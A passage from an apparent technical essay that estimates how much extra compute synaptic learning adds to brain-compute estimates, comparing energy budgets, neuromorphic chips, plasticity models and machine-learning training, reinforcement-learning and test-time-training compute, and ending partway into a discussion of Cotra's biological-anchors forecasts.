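An estimator should take both halves of the ratio from the same chip. *A 0.086-mm² 12.7-pJ/SOP 64k-Synapse 256-Neuron Online-Learning Digital Spiking Neuromorphic Processor* (2018) describes a chip called ODIN that uses as little as 12.7 picojoules per synaptic operation. It gives 26,600 picojoules for SpiNNaker, which runs neuron models as software on ordinary processor cores, so the two differ by a factor of about 2,000 before learning is counted.

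For instance, *A Memristive Synapse for Online STDP Learning and Inference in SNNs* (2026) presents a circuit that stores each weight as the resistance of a small component. In simulations, one STDP update takes about 64 picojoules. Dividing this by ODIN's figure gives an overhead of 5, but dividing by SpiNNaker's gives 0.002.

*Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) also points out that there is no standard way to measure these energies. Some figures include the power a chip uses while idle and others subtract it. ODIN's 12.7 picojoules is for the chip running at full speed. At the speed of real neurons, with each firing ten times per second, the figure rises to 54 picojoules, presumably because fewer operations share the idle power.

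Idle power can hide much of the learning overhead. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) reports that it makes up 58% to 88% of the total in published measurements of Loihi 2, Intel's newer chip. If signaling uses all the rest, learning takes five times as much energy as signaling, and the chip runs no slower, then switching on learning would raise the chip's total energy use by 60% to 210%, an apparent overhead of 0.6 to 2.1. Idle power dominates far more in the memristive circuit, where it is 138 microwatts, about two million times what the circuit would use on one update per second.

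Oh and Lee estimated energy use on Loihi 2 by multiplying the original Loihi's energy for every kind of event by a single factor, fitted to a published measurement. Their estimates therefore cannot show whether learning's energy use has fallen relative to signaling's. They are also uncertain, because the model was consistent with a second published measurement of the chip but gave a value 11 to 22 times too low for a third.

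#### Operations and energy

*SpikeBill* is more useful as a test of whether operation counts predict energy. Researchers who design spiking networks commonly estimate energy by multiplying the number of additions by 0.9 picojoules, the energy of one addition on an older type of chip. Oh and Lee recalculated the energy of three published networks for Loihi 2, including memory, communication and idle power. Their totals were at least 10 to 26 times the published ones under the most favorable assumptions, and 30 to 78 times under their standard assumptions. The totals were higher mainly because the chip must read a weight from memory for each spike at each synapse, which takes about 26 times as much energy as the addition.

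The gap is much wider when the data is farther away. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much.

Loihi's overhead of 5 may therefore reflect the extra reading and writing in an STDP update as much as the extra arithmetic. Energy use on these chips depends mostly on how much data moves and how far, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring the brain's computation from its energy use.

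### From the brain's energy budget to an overhead below one

Most of what the cortex spends on signals goes to restoring the balance of charged atoms across cell membranes. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated how much energy this takes in the human cortex, in molecules of ATP, the chemical that cells use as fuel. He divided the cortex's energy roughly as follows:

- Maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and supporting cells takes 38%.
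- Reversing the flows of charged atoms that spikes cause takes 13%.
- Releasing and recycling the chemicals at synapses takes a percent or two.
- Functions unrelated to signaling take about half. They include moving materials along axons and dendrites, chemical signaling inside cells, and general upkeep.

Carlsmith uses this budget to suggest that the learning overhead is below 1, assuming that energy roughly tracks computation. The chemistry of learning must draw on the half of the energy that does not go to signaling. Even if it used all of that half, learning would take about as much energy as signaling, for an overhead of 1. Some of that half certainly goes to transport and upkeep, so the overhead should be lower.

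The limit of 1 depends on counting resting voltages as part of signaling. A neuron needs a resting voltage to fire, but it uses that energy whether it fires or not, while the standard estimate counts operations only when spikes arrive. The half of the energy that does not go to signaling is almost four times the 13% that goes to spikes. By that comparison, the energy budget would limit the overhead to about 4 instead of 1, which would allow several rules that a limit of 1 would exclude.

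Lennie's budget also does not separate learning from the other functions in its half, so it can provide only an upper limit.

### Estimates of the energy used in plasticity

Jan Karbowski, a mathematician at the University of Warsaw, has tried to estimate directly how much energy plasticity uses. In *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* (2021), he cites his earlier estimate, from work on the molecules in dendritic spines, that plasticity uses about 4% to 11% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission.

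The 2021 paper reaches a similar conclusion from a model of learning. In the model, a synapse's strength depends on how active the sending and receiving neurons are, and it returns to a baseline over about an hour. Random fluctuations also disturb it, because a spine contains few molecules. Plasticity uses energy to keep these fluctuations from erasing the pattern of strengths. Karbowski found that plasticity uses at most 1% to 10% of the energy neurons use for electrical activity, unless the fluctuations are extremely large. The share could reach 100% if the fluctuations were about 20 times the average synaptic strength, which he considers implausible.

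If energy use were proportional to computation, an energy overhead of 4% to 11% would mean that learning takes 0.04 to 0.11 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, assuming 1 FLOP for signaling. Even the simplest version of STDP takes 2 FLOPs. One explanation is that the brain does much less computing for learning than an STDP program does, perhaps because few spikes change a synapse. Another is that the brain's learning operations take less energy than its signaling operations.

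Karbowski's model gives a reason to favor the second explanation. Without random fluctuations, plasticity in the model uses no energy once the synapses have settled. But a program would still have to apply the learning rule at each update, even though nothing changes, and that takes about five operations per synapse. The plasticity these equations describe can therefore use anything from no energy to as much as signaling does, while the FLOP count hardly changes.

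The result is still useful for estimating how much energy the brain uses to store memories. It is good evidence that plasticity does not account for most of the brain's energy use, provided the model includes the chemical processes that use the most energy. Karbowski used a simplified model partly because most of the molecular pathways in a spine are unknown.

### Fruit flies and synaptic caching

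Experiments on fruit flies seem to suggest that learning takes a lot of energy. Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, describe several of them:

- Researchers trained flies to associate two stimuli, with breaks between the training sessions so that a long-term memory formed. They then removed the food. The trained flies died about 20% sooner than untrained ones.
- Flies forming a long-term memory of something unpleasant doubled their sugar consumption.
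- Starving flies that had to form such a memory lived 30% less long.

Training without breaks produced a less permanent memory and took less energy. A simulation might do a similar number of STDP updates per pairing with or without breaks. The difference in energy seems to depend more on how durable the memory is than on how much calculation was needed to form it.

Karbowski objects that these studies did not measure energy use at synapses. Most of them measured the metabolism of the whole fly. In one, the researchers found that certain neurons used more energy while a long-term memory formed, but those neurons may have just been firing more. He also calculates that making new proteins, which long-term memories require, should take very little energy. A human spine's signaling machinery contains about 10,000 proteins, and replacing them every 3.7 days takes 52 to 65 ATP molecules per second.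 Across the whole cortex, this is about 0.01% of the energy used.

Li and van Rossum acknowledge that the energy needed to modify a synapse is not well known. The experiments show that forming a lasting memory can use a lot of a fly's energy, but not whether that energy goes to changing synapses or to extra signaling, so the results cannot be converted into a learning overhead.

#### Saving energy by delaying permanent changes

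Li and van Rossum used a model to study how a brain could store many memories if storing each one takes a lot of energy. They started with a single artificial neuron that learns to sort random patterns into two groups. Whenever the neuron gets a pattern wrong, the program adjusts all of the neuron's weights by a fixed amount. They assumed the energy each adjustment uses is proportional to its size.

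This way of learning wastes energy because later corrections partly undo earlier ones. A weight that rises by 1 fifty times and falls by 1 forty-eight times uses 98 units of energy but ends up only 2 units higher. For P patterns and N synapses, the energy used divided by the minimum needed to reach the same final weights is approximately

√(πP) / (2 − P/N).

With 1,000 synapses and 1,000 patterns, the ratio is about 56. It rises steeply as the number of patterns approaches the neuron's limit of 2,000. In the simulations, learning 1,900 patterns took about 900 times the minimum energy.

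Li and van Rossum's solution, synaptic caching, divides each weight into a temporary part and a permanent part. The program first makes each change in the temporary part, which takes little or no energy. When any synapse's temporary part exceeds a threshold, the program adds the temporary parts of all the neuron's synapses to their permanent parts and resets the temporary parts to zero. Many opposite changes cancel before this happens. If temporary changes take no energy and do not fade, the program can wait until learning is over to make them permanent and use only the minimum energy.

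The savings are smaller if temporary changes fade quickly or take energy to maintain. Under ideal conditions, a spiking network with a more realistic learning rule used 80% less energy. Caching also reduced the energy needed by a network trained with backpropagation to recognize handwritten digits. Without caching, that network used at least 20 times the minimum energy.

Caching could cut the energy by a factor of 900, but it roughly doubles the arithmetic. By Li and van Rossum's formula for learning time, the neuron with 1,900 patterns needs about 380,000 corrections. Without caching, each correction takes one addition per synapse, for a total of 3.8e8 FLOPs. With caching, the program still does these additions and also has to compare each temporary part with the threshold.

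This model shows that two systems can learn the same thing from the same examples with similar amounts of computation but enormously different energy use. It does not show that the brain saves energy this way, because the energy used for each change is an assumption.

### Whether energy tracks computation

There is some evidence that brain regions generally use more energy when they do more signaling. Lennie cites measurements in which the visual cortex used about 50% more glucose when people saw rich, flickering images than when they were in darkness or had their eyes closed.

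The relationship is much weaker for the brain as a whole. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that an analysis from Sharna Jamadar's laboratory found that a brain doing an active task uses only about 5% more energy than one at rest. Perhaps a resting brain computes nearly as much as a busy one. If it doesn't, total energy use is a poor measure of computation.

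Even the energy the brain uses for signaling may go mostly to communication rather than computation. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that computation takes about 0.1 watts in the human cortex, while communication takes 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. They count sending spikes along axons and releasing chemicals at synapses as communication, and what the receiving neuron does with its inputs as computation. The standard estimate represents that computation as an addition.

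Learning may need much less long-distance communication, because many of its chemical steps take place inside one synapse. If plasticity used 4% to 11% of the combined 3.6 watts, percentages borrowed from Karbowski for illustration, it would use 0.14 to 0.4 watts. That is an overhead of 0.04 to 0.11 relative to the signaling total, but 1.4 to 4 relative to the 0.1 watts for computation.

#### The price of a chemical step

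Lennie's figures let us compare the energy of signaling and learning at a single synapse. A spike uses 2.4e9 ATP molecules and reaches about 17,500 synapses, or roughly 140,000 molecules per synapse. At his average rate of 0.16 spikes per second, signaling uses about 22,000 molecules per synapse per second. The half of the cortex's energy that does not go to signaling is about 85,000 molecules per synapse per second.

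A single chemical step in learning can take far less energy than a spike through a synapse. Attaching a phosphate group to a protein, one of the main ways that cells switch proteins on and off, uses one molecule of ATP. If a model needed 1 FLOP to represent the spike and 1 FLOP to represent the chemical step, the FLOP for learning would correspond to 140,000 times less energy than the FLOP for the spike.

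The table applies this to several possibilities. Karbowski uses about 23,000 ATP molecules as the energy scale for variations in a synapse's strength, and the table treats this as the energy for one substantial change. The assumed compute is 3 FLOPs for each such change and 1 FLOP for each chemical step.

| What happens at the synapse | FLOPs per second | ATP molecules per second | Share of the 85,000 available |
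|---|---|---|---|
| A substantial change every hour | 0.0008 | 6 | Less than 0.01% |
| A substantial change at every spike | 0.5 | 3,700 | 4% |
| Ten variables that each change 100 times a second, using one ATP molecule each time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| A substantial change every millisecond | 3,000 | 2.3e7 | 270 times the total |

A brain does not have enough energy to rebuild its synapses every millisecond, which rules out the last possibility. The energy limit does not rule out davidad's proposal of ten fast variables. These would take about 2,000 times as many FLOPs as a substantial change at every spike, but only about a quarter as much energy.

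The estimate of one molecule per change is probably too low, because a variable that depended on a single molecule would be very noisy. But davidad's variables would fit within the available energy even if each change used up to 85 molecules. The energy argument therefore rules out frequent large changes in synaptic strength, which few people propose, but not the small, fast chemical changes that would make learning take a lot of compute to simulate.

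## Comparing the learning charge with training and inference in machine learning

Training an artificial network can take a billion times as much compute as running it once, mostly because the network trains on so many examples. A learning overhead for the brain leaves out the number of examples, so an overhead of 2 is not too small just because it is far below a billion.

### Compute per example and number of examples

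Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* calculates training compute by multiplying the compute for one example by the number of times the network processes an example. For a language model, each token is an example. Running the model takes about 2 FLOPs per weight per token, and training it takes about 6 because of the backward pass. *GradAlign* (2026) also uses these figures.

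A model with 1e9 weights takes 2e9 FLOP to process a token and 6e9 FLOP to learn from it. Training it on 1e11 tokens takes 6e20 FLOP, which is 3e11 times the compute for processing a single token. The backward pass accounts for a factor of 3 and the number of tokens for a factor of 1e11.

The same split accounts for the billionfold gap that Carlsmith gives between training the image classifier ResNet-152 and running it once. His training figure of 1e19 FLOP comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which calculates it as follows:

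1. One forward pass takes 11.4 billion multiply-adds, or 2.3e10 FLOPs.
2. The forward and backward passes together take three times as much, or 6.8e10.
3. The program went through 1.2 million images 128 times, so it processed about 150 million examples.
4. Multiplying these gives about 1e19 FLOP.

By this count, training took 460 million times as much compute as classifying one image. Carlsmith's ratio, a billion, is about twice as high, apparently because his figure of 1e10 FLOP per image counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. His ratio is roughly 3 (for the backward pass) times 150 million (for the number of examples) times 2 (for the difference in counting).

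OpenAI's other calculations give similar ratios. AlexNet and VGG are older image classifiers, and DQN learned to play Atari video games.

| Network | FLOPs to run once | Examples processed in training | Training FLOP | Training divided by one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5e6 | 1.6e8 | 2.4e15 | 4.8e8 |
| AlexNet | 1.5e9 | 1.1e8 | 4.9e17 | 3.2e8 |
| ResNet-152 | 2.3e10 | 1.5e8 | 1e19 | 4.6e8 |
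| VGG | 3.2e10 | 8.9e7 | 8.5e18 | 2.7e8 |

VGG takes about 6,000 times as much compute to run as DQN, but the ratios in the last column differ by less than a factor of two, because each network happened to process around 100 million examples.

### What these correspond to in a brain

The learning overhead corresponds to the extra compute per example, and the time a person spends learning corresponds to the number of examples. Suppose signaling takes 1e14 FLOP/s and the learning overhead is 2, so that signaling and learning together take 3e14 FLOP/s. A violin student has thirty one-hour lessons and can then play a one-minute tune.

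- Playing the tune takes 60 seconds at 1e14 FLOP/s, or 6e15 FLOP, if the student learns nothing from it.
- The lessons take 108,000 seconds at 3e14 FLOP/s, or 3.2e19 FLOP.

The lessons take 5,400 times as much compute as the performance, because they last 1,800 times as long and learning triples the compute used per second.

Adding plasticity to a FLOP/s figure therefore does not turn an inference estimate into a training estimate. The 3e14 FLOP/s is the speed a machine would need to learn as fast as the student does. It doesn't measure the total compute used over the thirty hours of lessons, or over the years in which the student learned to hold a bow and hear pitch. The opposite mistake is to multiply the brain's 1e14 FLOP/s by ResNet's factor of a billion and conclude that a brain that learns needs 1e23 FLOP/s, which counts an entire course of training in every second of learning.

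The size of the gap also means less for a brain than for ResNet, because a brain has no obvious unit comparable to a classifier's image. If the unit were a second of playing instead of a one-minute tune, the ratio for the same lessons would be 324,000 instead of 5,400. The factor of 3 doesn't depend on the unit, but it comes from backpropagation, and the brain's equivalent could be much larger. With davidad's overhead of about 1,000, the lessons would take about 1e22 FLOP.

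### Learning while acting

If a company trains a deployed language model on tokens the model has already processed, the forward pass runs twice, once during use and once during training. Use takes 2 FLOPs per weight per token and training takes 6, so learning takes three times as much compute as running the model. A system that learned from its activity as it happened, as a brain does, would need only the 4 FLOPs of the backward pass for learning, which is twice the compute of running the model.

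Most deployed models keep their weights fixed, but this is weak evidence that learning during use takes too much compute. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests apply to one particular set of weights, so an update makes them out of date. One set of weights can also serve many users, who may not want the model to change because of what someone else typed. Neither reason applies to a brain, which serves one person and isn't certified.

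### Learning within a context

A language model with fixed weights can still learn from its context, the text it can consult while producing an answer. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared this with updating the weights in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026). They gave a 9-billion-weight model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing one code library or correcting queries to one database. Tasks in the same setting had much in common, so experience with one could help with the next. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task.

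| What the model could change | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Its context, which included records of earlier attempts | 49.4% |
| Its context and its weights | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the context. These are the best results among several ways of choosing which attempts to keep. The averages may understate how much updating the weights helped. With earlier attempts in its context, the model looked up less information, but it often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work. Reinforcement learning on the weights partly restored those steps.

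A language model needs no backward pass to learn from context, but processing the extra text takes compute. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one. In a layer d units wide, this takes about 4d FLOPs per earlier token, while applying the layer's weights takes about 24d² FLOPs per new token. The two are equal when the context has 6d tokens, or 24,000 tokens if the layer is 4,000 units wide. At 128,000 tokens, attending to the context takes that layer about five times as much compute as applying its weights. Learning from context can therefore have a larger overhead than backpropagation, even though engineers count all of it as inference.

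The closest biological counterparts of a language model's context are probably continuing activity and short-term plasticity. Estimators usually count continuing activity as signaling and short-term plasticity as learning. A comparison between a brain estimate and a language model's inference compute should include short-term plasticity on the brain's side, because the inference figure already includes the model's short-term memory.

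The mathematics also blurs the boundary between training and inference. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) that linear attention, which uses less compute than standard attention to consult earlier tokens, is equivalent to a simple form of weight updating. The program treats a small table inside the layer as weights and adjusts it with each token so that the layer can retrieve information from earlier tokens. Whether this is learning or inference depends on whether one calls the table weights or memory.

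### Updating weights during use

Some systems also change their ordinary weights while in use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) calls this inference-time continual learning if the changes persist and affect later behavior. It applies the same term to systems that write to a lasting memory outside the weights.

Tandon and colleagues built a language model that learns from a long document as it reads. The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the program compares the model's predictions with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error, so the weights gradually store a compressed version of the earlier text. In tests of models with up to 3 billion weights, predictions improved with document length as much as they did in models that could look back at the whole document.

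The learning takes less compute than ordinary training because the model updates only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network, so the backward pass can stop at the start of that quarter. At 4 FLOPs for each weight in that quarter, the backward pass takes at most 1 FLOP per weight averaged over the whole network, compared with 2 for the forward pass. The learning overhead is therefore at most 0.5, leaving out the compute for attention to recent tokens. With a 128,000-token document, the model was 2.7 times as fast as one that used attention over the whole document, even including the time spent on learning.

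However, the model stores what it has read in the layers it updates, so it loses more information when it updates fewer of them. Tandon and colleagues chose a quarter after testing other fractions, and they expect that longer documents might need more.

Other methods make the updates faster. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) derives a closed-form solution, like those for some synapse models. The solution applies all the updates for a block of tokens at once while keeping a separate learning rate for each token. This requires calculating every error signal in the block with the weights from the start of the block. In tests on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, training was as fast as with other efficient methods.

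Engineers can also train a small set of added weights and leave the originals fixed, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did. The program must still send error signals back through the whole network, at about 2 FLOPs per weight, but it skips nearly all the calculation of weight changes, so the overhead falls from 2 to about 1.

Whether a system needs to change its weights depends on what it has to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested models on new subjects, facts that went out of date, and tasks that built on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning during use worked best for updating knowledge, though noisy rewards could mislead it. In other cases, tools and memory outside the model were enough.

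All these overheads are small. Using backpropagation on current chips, engineers can build a system that learns usefully during use, with the learning taking half to twice as much compute as running the system, but this does not show that a synapse works the same way.

### Starting points and sleep

ResNet-152 began with random weights, while a newborn's brain already has structure from evolution. That structure should reduce the number of examples a person needs, but it does not change the compute for each second of learning. Comparing a person's experience with a network's entire training run therefore leaves out whatever evolution contributed.

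The model built by Tandon and colleagues shows how much starting weights can affect later learning. Before the model read any test documents, a separate round of training chose starting weights that would make later updates work well. In a small demonstration, a model with these weights predicted text almost as well as one that could look back at everything it had read so far. The same kind of updating barely helped a model trained in the ordinary way. Choosing the starting weights is a bit like evolution, while updating them on a document is a bit like learning during a lifetime.

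The analogy is limited because a genome cannot specify every connection, as a model's starting weights do. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6e9 bits. Storing even one bit for each of 1e14 synapses would take more than 10,000 times as many. Evolution must therefore have supplied general wiring patterns and learning rules rather than a trained set of synaptic strengths. A newborn's brain is probably somewhere between a random network and a trained one.

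Hours of waking experience may understate the number of examples the brain learns from, because it may also learn during sleep. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. If the brain learns from this replay, it may process one experience many times, much as the program that trained ResNet used each image 128 times. An estimate that multiplies FLOP/s by all the seconds in a day, including sleep, already covers the compute for replay, because replay consists of ordinary spikes.

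Researchers have borrowed the idea for language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems with a periodic "sleep" phase that transfers information from a model's context into its weights. This phase takes extra compute but can run when nobody is using the model.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce its own examples. It attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute for training therefore goes to running the model.

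If the model generates k tokens for every token the program trains on, generation takes 2k FLOPs per weight and the update takes 6. The update therefore takes three quarters of the compute when k = 1, half when k = 3, and about 9% when k = 30.

The share of compute used for updates varies widely in real systems. Wilhelm and Kao measured this division in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) by training small language models on math problems with a fixed compute budget. When a simple rule scored the answers, the models often earned the most reward with about 72% of the compute used for updates. When another model scored the reasoning, the best share fell to about 44%, partly because the scoring used some of the budget. The best share also depended on how the researchers judged the results.

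*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-weight model whose training used about 4.5 times as much compute for generating answers as for updating weights. On the count above, the model generated 13 or 14 tokens for each one used in training. One reason is that it answered each problem 16 times, and the training method learns by comparing the answers. If all 16 were right or all were wrong, there was nothing to compare, so the program discarded them and generated more.

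Game-playing programs can be even more lopsided. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times to choose each move. Training once on the resulting position takes as much compute as three more runs. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the games and 64 newer, faster ones to update the network.

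| Case | Share of compute for running the network | Share for updating it | Updating divided by running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each generated token used once | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| Wilhelm and Kao, answers scored by a rule | 28% | 72% | 2.6 |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 82% | 18% | 0.22 |
| 800 runs per move, each position used once | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

The last column is the closest counterpart of the brain's learning overhead. A training run can take an enormous amount of compute while the learning overhead stays far below 1, because the system runs a large amount of inference for each thing it learns.

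Reinforcement learning also changes the ratio of training to inference compute for a single example. In INTELLECT-2, each token used in training takes about 33 FLOPs per weight, including the compute for tokens that were generated and discarded. Generating one answer for a user takes 2 FLOPs per weight per token, so the ratio is about 16 instead of 3. For AlphaZero, the ratio is close to 1 if the finished program does as much search per move as it did in training.

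#### Time and compute

Many published figures for reinforcement learning are shares of time, which are a poor guide to shares of FLOPs. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues cite measurements in which generating the model's attempts took from 70% to more than 90% of each training step's time (*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026). In their own tests, generation took 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with longer reasoning.

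Generation is slow for the number of FLOPs it uses because a model produces one token at a time. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that the chip keeps reloading the model's weights and its record of earlier tokens, so memory speed limits generation more than arithmetic speed does. Many chips also sit idle while the longest attempts finish. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's maximum FLOP/s, compared with 15% to 35% for ordinary training.

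Suppose generation runs at 5% of the hardware's maximum FLOP rate and updating runs at 35%. If the program trains once on every generated token, generation accounts for 25% of the FLOPs but 70% of the time. Treating that 70% as a share of compute would imply that updating uses 0.43 times as much compute as generation, when it actually uses 3 times as much.

#### Learning from selected experience

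A brain that learns by trial and error also produces its own examples. The standard estimate already counts the compute for producing them as signaling, whether the person is acting or only imagining what to do. If people learn from a small share of what they think about, as AlphaZero learns from a small share of the positions it searches, the learning overhead could be well below 2. This fits Byrnes's guess that one kind of learning is relevant to less than 1% of spikes through synapses.

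However, a training program can store an attempt as text, wait for the score, and rerun the attempt through the network if it is worth learning from. A synapse cannot rerun its past activity, so it may have to keep an eligibility trace of every spike in case a reward follows. If these traces take 4 FLOPs per spike, the learning overhead would be at least 4 even if a reward almost never came.

### Whether learning needs a larger network

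The comparisons so far assume that a network needs as many connections to perform a task as to learn it. Marblestone suggested that the brain may need its many neurons mainly for learning, and if he is right, the assumption would fail. He also told Open Philanthropy that the hard part might be online learning, meaning learning from each experience as it arrives.

Artificial networks provide some support for his suggestion. In pruning, engineers train a network, delete its weakest connections and train the rest a little more. Song Han and colleagues reported in 2015 that they could cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. The compute for classifying an image fell less, to about 30% of the original, because the program uses some weights many times per image and pruning removed a smaller share of those.

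Pruning shows that a trained network can have many more connections than it needs, but it doesn't show whether the network needed them to learn. In a 2019 paper, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested this by pruning small image classifiers by 80% to 90% or more, resetting the remaining weights to their values from before training, and training the smaller networks from there. These learned as well as the full networks. When they gave the same connections new random starting values, the networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. A small network could therefore learn the task if it had lucky starting values, and the extra connections seem to have made the full network more likely to contain such a small network. Evolution might have given the brain good starting values, and the brain would then need fewer spare connections than this experiment suggests.

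Distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one, gives more mixed evidence. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights, used its answers to train a model with 32 billion weights. Jaghouar and colleagues compare both models with QwQ-32B, which also has 32 billion weights but was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Math competition (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
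|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 64.1 |
| 32-billion-weight model trained on its answers | 69.9 | 55.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.6 | 66.1 |

The imitator kept most of DeepSeek-R1's ability with a twentieth of the weights. But QwQ-32B did better than the imitator, and about as well as DeepSeek-R1, so learning these skills apparently did not require the larger network. The imitator also saves little compute, because it uses 32 billion weights per token, only 14% fewer than the roughly 37 billion that DeepSeek-R1 uses.

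If Marblestone is right, the learning overhead understates how much compute the ability to learn requires. Suppose an adult brain could perform all its practiced skills with a tenth of its synapses, and that those synapses carried 30% of the spikes, by analogy with AlexNet. Signaling would fall from 1e14 to 3e13 FLOP/s. A full-sized brain with a learning overhead of 2 needs 3e14 FLOP/s, so a system that learns would need ten times the compute of one that only performs those skills, instead of three times.

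The saving could be smaller for the brain, for two reasons. Children's brains lose large numbers of synapses as they develop, so the usual count of 1e14 may already describe a pruned network. AlexNet also had only one task, and connections that one skill doesn't need may be essential to another. Han's team also had to train the full network before they could prune it, so a smaller network would reduce the compute for running copies of a trained brain, but not for the learning that came first.

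## Using the figure to estimate training compute without counting learning twice

Forecasters often start from a brain estimate to predict how much compute it will take to train an AI system that can do what people do. The estimate has to include learning if they multiply the brain's FLOP/s by the length of a childhood, but if they use it to choose the size of an artificial network, including learning can make the result a hundred times too high.

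Ajeya Cotra used both methods in a draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

### Multiplying by the length of a lifetime

Cotra's lifetime method assumes that training takes about as much compute as a child's brain uses while growing up. She puts the brain's compute at 1e15 FLOP/s and the time from infancy to peak productivity at 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years. Multiplying these gives a lifetime total of 1e24 FLOP.

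The brain figure has to include learning because no other term in the method accounts for it. A total based on signaling alone is the compute for running a network with fixed connection strengths for 32 years, and that network would learn almost nothing. If the figure already includes learning, a forecaster who also multiplies by 3 to account for a backward pass counts learning twice.

The table gives lifetime totals for 1e14 synapses. Davidad used 3e8 seconds when he compared his estimate with Byrnes's. That is about nine and a half years, or 14 years of 16-hour waking days.

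| FLOPs per synapse per second | Brain FLOP/s | Total over 3e8 seconds | Total over 1e9 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Byrnes) | 1e14 | 3e22 | 1e23 |
| 7 (1 for signaling and 6 for STDP) | 7e14 | 2.1e23 | 7e23 |
| 11 (1 for signaling and 10 for learning) | 1.1e15 | 3.3e23 | 1.1e24 |
| 1,000 (davidad) | 1e17 | 3e25 | 1e26 |

An error in the compute estimate for learning carries over to the total. Davidad's figure is 1,000 times Byrnes's, so his lifetime total is also 1,000 times higher. Increasing the number of seconds from 3e8 to 1e9 also raises the total, by slightly more than a learning overhead of 2 does.

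The compute overhead of learning can cancel out when a forecaster compares two periods of the same life. Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as that engineer's next year of work. The overhead doesn't change this ratio if the engineer keeps learning at the same rate. If a snapshot of the engineer's brain with fixed connection strengths does the year of work instead, an overhead of 10 raises the ratio to about 220.

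Cotra does not treat 1e24 FLOP as the answer. She sets her median about 1,000 times higher, at 1e27, for several reasons:

- AI systems need more experience than people do. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice.
- Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects.
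- Human-made devices tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Cotra thinks training is more like manufacturing.

None of these reasons concerns the work of changing synapses. Her factor of 1,000 happens to match davidad's 1,000 FLOPs, but it does not account for learning in the brain and cannot replace an allowance that does.

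### Cannell's comparison with GPT-3

Jacob Cannell compared GPT-3's training compute with the lifetime compute of the parts of the cortex that process language. He assumed these parts make up about a tenth of the brain and run at 1e13 FLOP/s. That is 1e22 FLOP over 1e9 seconds, though he also gave 1e21 as a low figure. Training GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP, or 30 times his higher figure. Cannell concluded that the brain uses somewhat less compute and far less data, because it works like a much larger network that learns more from each example.

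His brain total includes no separate compute for learning, but two thirds of the GPT-3 total comes from the backward pass. The comparison is fairer if both totals include learning or both leave it out.

| What the comparison includes | Language cortex (FLOP) | GPT-3 (FLOP) | GPT-3 divided by cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell's original figures | 1e22 | 3e23 | 30 |
| Signaling and forward passes only | 1e22 | 1e23 | 10 |
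| Learning on both sides, brain overhead of 6 | 7e22 | 3e23 | 4 |
| Learning on both sides, brain overhead of 29 | 3e23 | 3e23 | 1 |
| Learning on both sides, brain overhead of 1,000 | 1e25 | 3e23 | 0.03 |

The brain therefore uses less compute than GPT-3 only if its learning overhead is below about 29. Most of the simple learning rules have overheads well below that, but davidad's estimate is far above it.

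In a 2022 comparison, Cannell had put the language cortex at 1e24 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-3. The difference arose because he converted the brain's 1e14 operations per second into 1e16 FLOP/s for hardware that processes every connection, including the silent ones. It has nothing to do with learning. Anyone adding a learning overhead to one of his totals first needs to know which way he was counting.

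### Choosing the size of an artificial network

Cotra relies much more on her second method. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, she gives the three versions of it a combined weight of 65%, compared with 5% for the lifetime method. It uses the brain to decide how large an artificial network should be, and then uses experience with artificial networks to predict how much training a network of that size needs:

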